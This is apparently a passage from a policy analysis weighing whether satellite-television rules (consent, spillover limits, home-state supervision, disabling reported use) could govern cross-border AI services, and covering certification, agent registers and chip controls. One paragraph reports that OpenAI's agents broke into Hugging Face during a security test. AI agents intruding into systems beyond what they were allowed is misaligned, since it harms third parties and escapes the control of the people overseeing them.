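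The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the chairs' four "areas of emerging convergence". The first is that AI holds great promise if countries weigh its risks and build capacity. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, so poorer ones need investment. The third is that governments and companies must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. None of these points settles whether a government may block a foreign chatbot or whether a provider may withdraw one.

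The Dialogue meets next in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the General Assembly has so far provided for no sessions after that. A government that dislikes the Dialogue can therefore oppose renewing its mandate instead of walking out, as the United States did with UNESCO.

The General Assembly also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess evidence for the Dialogue. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel. Its first report found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. The report attributed the gap between countries to differences in their access to AI and in their capacity to influence how it develops.

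The panel's chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise its evidence. The MacBride Commission, by contrast, did recommend policies. The panel's approach gives opponents less to attack, but it leaves governments to draw their own conclusions from figures that mostly confirm what they already believe about dependence.

The ITU has more formal power. Its Plenipotentiary Conference, held every four years, can amend the ITU's Constitution, and amendments bind the members that accept them. The conference can also pass resolutions that direct the organisation's own work. Resolution 214, on AI, is one of these resolutions. It affects what the ITU's staff and study groups do, but it does not regulate AI services.

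Before the November 2026 conference in Doha, the United States proposed changing even this limited text. According to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, the United States wanted to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", remove references to shared concerns, and prohibit the ITU from supporting work on AI governance, regulation and ethics. Other governments wanted to reopen negotiations on the International Telecommunication Regulations. When that treaty was last revised, in 2012, only 89 of the 144 participating states signed immediately, because of disagreements about the internet.

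The conference ended on 27 November. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the 194 member states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists the agreed priorities on AI as secure and interoperable use, international standards, and help for developing countries in building skills. This summary still uses the word "AI" but does not mention regulation or ethics. At the end of November, only authorised users could read the provisional Final Acts, so the public could not see how much of the American proposal had survived.

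### What governments want in 2026

In September 2025 the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. It still sent a White House adviser to Geneva, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The United States prefers groups that it organises itself, such as Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips and other materials for AI. Pax Silica had 24 signatories, including the EU, by the end of June 2026.

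This position only partly matches the one American delegates took on satellite television. The US still opposes rules that a UN majority might write. But in the 1970s it wanted American programmes to reach everyone, whereas in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep two models from foreigners. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of Pax Silica now want assurances that they will keep access to American models.

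China argues for both sovereignty and access. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 asks companies that supply AI abroad to respect other countries' sovereignty and strictly obey their laws. The initiative would not require the receiving state's prior consent, but it puts that state's law first, as China does at home. In Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues, summarising a private discussion among experts, describe it as short on clear commitments, with no Western participants and few African ones.

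Published models may be China's more useful contribution. In *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, a report from the Chinese state news agency, Wang and Chen (2026) cite Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN panel, who argued in Geneva that open-source AI lets developing countries adapt the technology to local needs. The argument serves Chinese companies, but it also applies to any model whose weights a country can download, whereas nobody could copy Reuters in this way in 1980.

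On 2 September, G20 ministers, including China's, issued a statement in favour of innovation and workforce training. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents it as the American answer to China's organisation, but it is hardly a rival offer if Chinese ministers joined it. The American and Chinese presidents also agreed in May 2026 to start a direct government dialogue on AI outside the UN, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

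The EU wants rules based on human rights and already applies its own AI law to foreign providers. In Geneva its representative called for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. By contrast, EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement by the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that speaks jointly with China.

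This omission fits the priorities governments gave before the meeting. In consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only participants to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The omission does not prove that developing countries reject human rights in AI. EJIL: Talk! found no such reference in Japan's statement either, and Uruguay, itself a member of the developing countries' group, called for AI grounded in human rights law.

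The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asks for financing and measurable progress. Experience in the 1980s supports that request. Western governments accepted promises of training and equipment more readily than other parts of the information order, and UNESCO's programme then received very little money. The chairs' summary of the Dialogue calls for sustained investment, but the Dialogue has no fund of its own.

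### The proposal to copy Intelsat

Following another satellite precedent would give countries a share in the technology itself. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research group Forethought, suggests modeling a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the satellite consortium Intelsat. AGI here means AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work.

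Members of Intelsat paid for the system in proportion to their use. In exchange, they received satellite service, a return on their investment, free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, and the right to run their own ground stations. The rules guaranteed the United States at least 50.5 percent of the votes until the members renegotiated. But important decisions required another 12.5 percent, so the United States also needed some European support. The network covered every continent by 1969, five years after the first agreements.

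Broadcasting rules could at most help a state keep a service out or share the frequencies fairly. Joint ownership would address the fear of losing access, because members would own part of the system and vote on its use. Each government also controlled the ground stations on its territory, so it could join without accepting every programme. A member of an AI consortium could similarly run the shared model in its own data centres and set conditions for its use there.

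The comparison is weaker on cost and security. The US government developed much of the early satellite technology and controlled all the rockets, whereas private companies have built the leading AI models and own most of the chips. AI also matters more to armed forces, and American export controls hindered Intelsat's access to military technology even in the 1960s and 1970s. A consortium would protect its members from an order like the one to Anthropic only if the United States agreed to exempt it from such orders.

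Within a month of the US satellite law of 1962, the US government decided to keep the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations, because it expected them to demand one vote for each country and feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays. Forethought suggests that an AI project might also begin with a few founders who have full access to the technology, and offer others more limited membership later. This would make agreement quicker, but the developing countries that now ask the UN for capacity would have a further objection, that they were again joining a system others had designed.

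## Which satellite rules could work for AI, and which could not?

Of the four main satellite rules, the duty to disable unauthorised use after a complaint suits AI best, as long as a company still runs the model. Home-state supervision could work among countries that share minimum standards. It is also the only rule that would do much about open-weight models, because the home government can act before a developer publishes them. Geoblocking already does most of what a spillover rule would require. Requiring the receiving state's consent is technically possible for a chatbot, but it would mostly benefit governments that censor.

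### How AI differs from television

A satellite channel sends the same programme to everyone in its footprint, while a chatbot answers one person's question and may answer the next person differently. The complaint that satellites would saturate a captive audience is therefore weaker against a chatbot. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also protects the right to seek information as well as receive it, and typing a question is a way of seeking it.

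A chatbot's private answers are also harder to supervise than broadcasts. The Copenhagen judges in the Roj TV case watched fifteen hours of programmes and saw what the viewers had seen. A regulator cannot see what a chatbot tells other people, so it has to ask its own questions. If one answer in 10,000 breaks the law and the regulator asks 10,000 ordinary questions, it has a 37 percent chance of finding no violations. It needs about 30,000 questions to reduce that chance to 5 percent. At the same rate, a service that answers 100 million questions a day would give 10,000 unlawful answers. Testers who know what to ask will find violations faster, but will learn less about how common violations are.

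Governments have more control over chatbots than they had over direct satellite broadcasts, because a chatbot's traffic passes through the receiving country's own networks. The governments that wanted a consent rule in the 1970s had few other ways to keep foreign programmes out. Today a government can order its internet providers to block a chatbot, so it needs less help from other states.

The ITU also has leverage over its members that no AI body has. Satellites on the same frequency can interfere with each other, so every country with a satellite needs the others to follow the rules. Chatbots don't interfere with each other in this way, and an American provider loses nothing if its government ignores a complaint from Brazil.

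Supporters of international AI rules can reply that providers already refuse service to whole countries, which shows that territorial rules are workable for hosted models. They can also reply, less convincingly, that governments have something to control because the most capable hosted models come from a few companies and need huge numbers of scarce chips. But only a few countries can withhold advanced chips, whereas any country can cause radio interference. Control over chips therefore gives the United States and its allies power over other countries without giving those countries any in return.

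Some differences between AI and satellite television strengthen the receiving state's case. An AI service collects what people type, whereas a television dish sends nothing back. An AI agent can deal with businesses in a country where it has no users. AI can also harm people in places where nobody offers it, because AI-made propaganda and phishing messages can target people in any country (Trager, Harack et al., *International Governance of Civilian AI*, 2023).

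In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites California's lawsuit against OpenAI as a test of whether the company's safeguards were adequate. The agents were not serving customers anywhere at the time, so rules about where a service is available do not cover the harm. Home-state supervision could cover it, because it applies to all of the provider's conduct.

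### Notifying the receiving state and obtaining its agreement

Under the UN's 1982 principles, the sending state has to notify and consult the receiving state. If the same rule applied to chatbots, the United States would have to notify and consult Kenya before OpenAI opened its service there, and it is hard to imagine an American government accepting this. A receiving state could more easily put the duty on the company, as China does with its registration rules. By November 2025, China's register held 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026).

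Breaches of a rule requiring a government's agreement would be easy to detect, since an official only has to open the website from inside the country. Deciding what needs agreement is harder. A television channel could keep its character for years, but AI providers replace their models every few months. If a provider released four models a year and each of 190 governments could ask for consultations on each one, the provider might face 760 consultations a year. A single agreement for the whole service would avoid this, but the government might have approved a model that the provider no longer uses.

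Poorer countries would probably bear much of the harm if AI providers had to negotiate country by country. Providers would start with the richest markets and might never reach the others. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that fewer than 10 percent of people in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America used AI.

When a model is built into another company's product, the seller would have to notify, because it knows where its customers are, while the model's provider sees only requests from the seller's servers. The seller would also have to name the model, which a government could have trouble checking. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a partial solution in China, where since September 2025 AI-generated content has had to carry machine-readable data identifying the system that produced it. A seller that wants to hide its supplier can strip out the data, so the rule would work mainly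 with honest companies.

A consent rule would not work for open weights, because publication makes a model available in every country at once and a single state's refusal would block it everywhere. Notice could still be useful. Under paragraph 12 of the UN General Assembly's principles, states should inform the UN Secretary-General about their satellite television activities, and the Secretary-General should pass the information on to UN agencies, scientists and the public. A similar notice before the release of a powerful open model would give governments time to test it and prepare, without giving any of them a veto. The developer's home state would have to enforce this duty, because published weights cannot be recalled if the notice comes late.

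### Using all technical means to limit spillover

If states applied No. 23.13 of the ITU Radio Regulations to hosted chatbots, each provider would have to keep its service out of countries it does not intend to serve. It could comply by geoblocking and checking phone numbers and bank cards, and a government could test these barriers from inside its territory.

The original reason for the rule does not apply to AI, though. A satellite beam crosses a border whether or not anyone there wants it, while a person with a VPN deliberately seeks out the foreign service. Engineers could also narrow a beam without learning anything about the viewers, but an AI provider can reduce spillover further only by learning more about its users. A duty to use "all" technical means could lead to passport checks. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests to a model affects privacy more directly than monitoring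 how companies train it. The older wording, which required reduction as far as "practicable", would therefore suit AI better than the current text.

A duty that is too strict can also close a service to everyone, as the American order to Anthropic did in June 2026. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The Commerce Department had lifted the controls by 1 July without explaining them (Zafar, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, 2026).

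When another company sells a product that includes the model, that company would have to limit where people can use it, and the model's provider could require this by contract. A contract alone is weak protection, as the ITU's Radio Regulations Board found when it refused to accept Starlink's terms of service as compliance. A government could detect a breach by buying the product. The rule would work about as well as the seller's own controls.

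The duty in No. 23.13 would have almost no effect on open weights, because a developer that has published a model's weights has no technical means left to limit where people use them. It can refuse downloads from certain countries or exclude them in the licence, but people will copy the files. No. 23.13 would not support a government that argued the developer could have limited spillover by not publishing, since the rule governs how a state designs a satellite and does not require the state to give the satellite up.

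### Supervision by the home state

If Europe's country-of-origin rule applied to hosted chatbots, the United States or China would be responsible for supervising most of the leading providers. Each provider's home state would check that it met shared minimum standards, and other governments would rely on those findings and their own tests.

Those shared standards do not exist yet. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies four differences between national rules. Reporting duties vary in whether they specify a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence. Some countries regulate AI in general, and others regulate it sector by sector. Laws differ on who must test a model and whether a bad result has consequences. Bans differ in whether they cover uses of AI or model capabilities, and in whether they allow exceptions. Peru, Chile,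 France, Germany and Singapore rely only on absolute bans, while other jurisdictions allow some of the same things under conditions.

Standards on conduct would be the easiest to share. Most countries already have laws against fraud or sexual images of children, but only a few prohibit a model because of its capabilities. Countries could also start from companies' own practices. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most advanced models, though most such measures were still voluntary.

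Unequal power is a more serious obstacle than the wording of laws. The European states of 1989 all sent and received television, so each had a reason to supervise its own channels if it wanted the others to do the same. Most countries would only receive AI. Kenya, for example, would promise to admit American chatbots without getting comparable access or influence in return. The rule could work for a group of countries with similar laws and some AI industry of their own, or for a bloc like the EU, which already uses a lead supervisor for data protection.

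Home-state supervision is easier to apply when a model is built into another company's product, because two governments can divide the work. The provider's home state would check the model, and the seller's home state would check the product. A regulator that found a fault in the product would need technical documents from the model's provider to trace the cause, and shared rules could require the provider to supply them.

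The home state has one good opportunity to regulate an open-weight model, before publication, when it could require tests for dangerous capabilities and forbid the release of a model that fails. Afterwards, a receiving state cannot suspend a file the way it can a television channel, and anyone who retrains the model abroad comes under a different state's supervision. One country outside the system could also defeat the rule. If American law prevented a release and Chinese law allowed a comparable one, people everywhere could download the Chinese model. The rule would delay the spread of dangerous models but not prevent it, though the delay may be worth a good deal.

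### Disabling unauthorised use after a complaint

The ITU's Resolution 22 is closest to what AI providers already do. Under a similar rule for AI, a government would report that people in its territory were using a service without authorisation. The provider would have to cut off access, and its home state would have to ensure that it did. The Radio Regulations Board held that Iran did not have to find every Starlink terminal before the operator had to act, and a government should likewise not have to find every AI account. A provider has users' internet addresses, phone numbers and payment records, which the complaining government usually lacks. The government could check compliance by trying to use the service.

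This rule also demands less than a spillover rule, because the provider only has to respond to complaints, not investigate all its customers in advance. But when Anthropic closed resellers' accounts, new ones replaced them. A provider could substantially reduce unauthorised use without ending it, so a fair rule would judge the provider's effort and not require it to remove every unauthorised user.

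The duty to disable lacks a legal basis for AI. A binding treaty requires satellite terminals to be licensed, but a person needs no licence to open a website. States would have to agree on when the use of a foreign AI system is unauthorised. If a service were unlawful until the receiving state approved it, the duty to disable would amount to requiring prior consent. The better default is to treat a service as lawful until a state restricts it for stated reasons.

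Resolution 22 has two further weaknesses that would also affect AI. As the ITU's Board reads it, an operator has to locate and disable terminals only if it is able to. An AI company could try to avoid a similar duty by collecting little information about where its users are, which would protect their privacy but make the rule harder to enforce. The resolution also carries no sanction, and governments could not solve this problem for AI by threatening a provider's frequencies.

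If the model is inside another company's product, the government would complain first to the seller, which can switch the product off in one country. If that failed, it would turn to the model's provider, which can cancel the seller's access, but this would also affect lawful customers elsewhere. If the model's weights are open, nobody can disable the copies. The rule still reaches hosting sites, which can remove a file, and cloud companies, which can stop running the model for their customers, but it does not reach a model on someone's own computer.

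| Rule | Hosted chatbot | Model inside another company's product | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify, consult and agree | Workable if the provider has the duty, but easy to abuse | Workable if the seller names the model honestly | Only notice before release survives |
| Limit spillover | Workable through geoblocking, with leaks | Partly workable, through the seller | Almost no effect |
| Home-state supervision | Workable among states with similar rules | Workable if both home states cooperate | Works before release only |
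| Disable reported use | Best fit, but needs a new legal basis | Workable, through the seller first | Fails, except for hosting sites and cloud companies |

### Certifying states

Several current proposals resemble the satellite rules but mostly come from other sources. Schoemaker does draw on the satellite dispute, for lessons about how to organise negotiations. Forethought's proposal for a joint AI project copies Intelsat's ownership structure and does not involve broadcasting rules.

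Trager and colleagues have the most developed plan, modelled on the regulation of aviation, shipping and money laundering. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies, for meeting minimum standards on civilian AI. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to those countries. To keep its certificate, a state might have to write these bans into its law. Countries with few inspectors could ask the organisation to monitor their companies.

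The regime that Trager, Kreps and Harack propose in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* is close to home-state supervision, with exclusion from trade as the sanction. That sanction would give the regime some of the hold over its members that the ITU gets from radio interference. They suggest that a few major countries could begin and others would then join to keep their access to those markets.

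As evidence, the full report cites the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body against money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. These figures show that pressure on states can change their laws. They are weaker evidence of a decline in money laundering, which the report describes as hard to measure.

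Those who proposed the plan acknowledge two of its three main problems. Software is harder to stop at a border than goods, and the most powerful states have different interests in AI regulation. A small club could agree faster but would have less legitimacy elsewhere. If the United States stayed out, the members would have to ban products that use American AI or drop the sanction. The US government has rejected central international control of AI, so it would probably stay out.

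The other problem is detection, because customs officers inspecting an aircraft part cannot tell whether a foreign engineer used a chatbot to design it. A ban could realistically cover AI services and products with AI built in, but not every good that AI helped to make.

Trager and colleagues think that trade law would allow the bans, because it has exceptions for safety and security and forbids only arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. An older dispute supports them, provided that the certification system for AI is flexible. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles. It objected that the ban in effect required other countries to copy the American programme. In 2001 it accepted a revised version that allowed different methods with comparable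 results.

The proposal's technical threshold is also dated. It would require licences for models trained with more than a set number of operations, for example 10²⁴. Ansari explains that developers can avoid such thresholds by reusing parts of existing models or by applying more computing power when the model answers. A capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in one design might take only 10²⁴ in another.

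Some mechanisms for cooperation are appearing without a treaty. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses governments partly on their cross-border capacity, looking for mutual recognition of certificates, joint investigations and decisions about foreign AI providers. This criterion measures activity more than results, so Italy's order against DeepSeek would count even though the service stayed online.

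### Registering foreign agents

A government could also require every AI agent that does business in its territory to have an identifiable owner. Blycha and colleagues propose a register that ties each agent to a person or company, along with software that checks an agent's authority before it acts. Businesses would admit only registered agents. *How to Count AIs* (2026) also proposes a public registry that links agents to known people, and borrows ideas from company registers and anti-money-laundering checks. Both proposals would give agents something like the licence that a satellite terminal needs, although neither is modelled on radio law.

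A register would help most with agents that need to be trusted, for example to sign contracts or make payments. It would do little about an agent that works through its customer's browser and looks like the customer. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside their framework as one of its limits, and they have not yet tested it in practice. *How to Count AIs* accepts that registration will eventually need international coordination.

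That coordination will be difficult. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which examines China's national system of agent identities, compares a Chinese agent's registration to a Chinese identity card, which is not valid for travel abroad. No agreement yet exists on recognising agents' identities across borders. The paper adds that a country with strong legal protections must not help a country without them to trace the person behind an agent, unless that person gets equivalent due process. It therefore predicts that the market for agents will split between countries with strong protections and countries without them.

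Conflicting rules could also split cross-border AI deployment. *AI Identity* gives the example of an agent that meets the EU's transparency requirements but violates China's labelling rules. Technical standards could solve that problem, since one agent can carry two labels, but not the problem of a government that wants a register to find out who is asking what.

### Tying computation to a state

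The third kind of proposal fixes which country's law applies to the computing itself. Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* deals with AI that runs on satellites. In its example, an American bank's fraud detection model runs on a satellite that passes over a country with strict data laws, or one under American sanctions, twenty minutes after the data leaves New York. Under a rule borrowed from shipping, the law of the satellite's "digital flag state" would apply to it wherever it was.

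Flag-state jurisdiction fits satellites well, and the Outer Space Treaty already leaves a space object under the jurisdiction of the state that registers it. It is less useful as a general rule for AI, because AI companies could register their computers in countries with lenient rules, as shipowners often do with ships. A flag also does not settle the claims of the state where the bank's customers live. EU data protection law, for example, can apply to companies abroad that handle the data of people in the Union.

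Other proposals would build controls into the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers how one country, two countries, a treaty body with inspectors or the industry itself could use such controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that governments should make access to their markets conditional on chips with verifiable controls. These controls would also restrict people who run open-weight models for hostile purposes, so rules on chips are among the few that could still affect a model after publication.

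According to the paper, the main obstacle is adoption rather than engineering, and the nearly 200 countries that follow common aviation standards are a reason for hope. But the controls would not cover chips already in use, and small models run on ordinary laptops. Governments that buy their chips abroad would also have to trust the countries that control the mechanism. Many would then depend on foreign chip makers instead of foreign AI companies.

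### What a consent rule would give to governments that censor

A government that censors can already block a foreign chatbot, though some of its citizens can get around the block. A consent rule, or a broad duty to disable unauthorised use, would require the provider and its home state to help enforce the block. Suppose Turkey blocked a chatbot for insulting its president. Users there could still reach it with a VPN. If the provider had a duty to disable their access, it would have to look for Turkish phone numbers and bank cards and close the accounts, which might also cut off Turks living in Germany.

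This is a strong objection, and the Starlink dispute has made it concrete. Tech Policy Press' *Global Fight Over Who Governs Communications Satellites Heats Up* says that some of the most vocal states in the satellite debate have "questionable human rights records". Their support does not make every demand for control a demand for censorship. Hagelin noted in 1981 that opponents of the American position on free flow included countries with relatively open media as well as countries with closed media. Governments can have good reasons to want a foreign AI company to give them notice, name a contact person and protect personal data, and none of these requires a veto.

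Human rights texts do not automatically prevent abuse either. On the day it adopted the satellite principles, the General Assembly also passed a resolution on information that recalled Articles 19 and 29 of the Universal Declaration. Under Article 29, nobody may exercise the Declaration's rights contrary to the purposes and principles of the UN. A government could use such general wording to justify almost any restriction. The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a better basis because it requires restrictions to be necessary.

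States could write that test into a complaint procedure. The complaining government would have to cite a published law and one of the Covenant's aims, and show that an independent court had approved the request. It would have to ask for the narrowest effective measure, such as disabling Grok's undressing function instead of the whole chatbot. The restriction would expire unless the court renewed it. The provider would tell users why they had lost access and keep their identities confidential. Turkey's complaint about insults would probably fail, since the UN Human Rights Committee has criticised laws that protect heads of state from disrespect.

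No existing body is suited to apply the test. The ITU's Board has no authority over human rights, and the Human Rights Committee's views on individual cases are not binding. If the provider's home state decided, the United States would probably reject most requests, and complaining governments would have little reason to use the procedure. Requiring those governments to join the Covenant would not help much, because Iran is a party and censors anyway, and China signed in 1998 but has never ratified it.

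A narrower rule would avoid some of this difficulty. Many extradition treaties apply only to acts that are crimes in both countries, and a duty to disable AI services could have the same condition. It would cover sexual images of children, fraud and some intimate deepfakes, but not criticism of a government. The home state would only have to act against what its own law already forbids, so it would not have to trust a censor's motives. Such a rule would not satisfy governments whose main concern is cultural influence or dependence on foreign companies.
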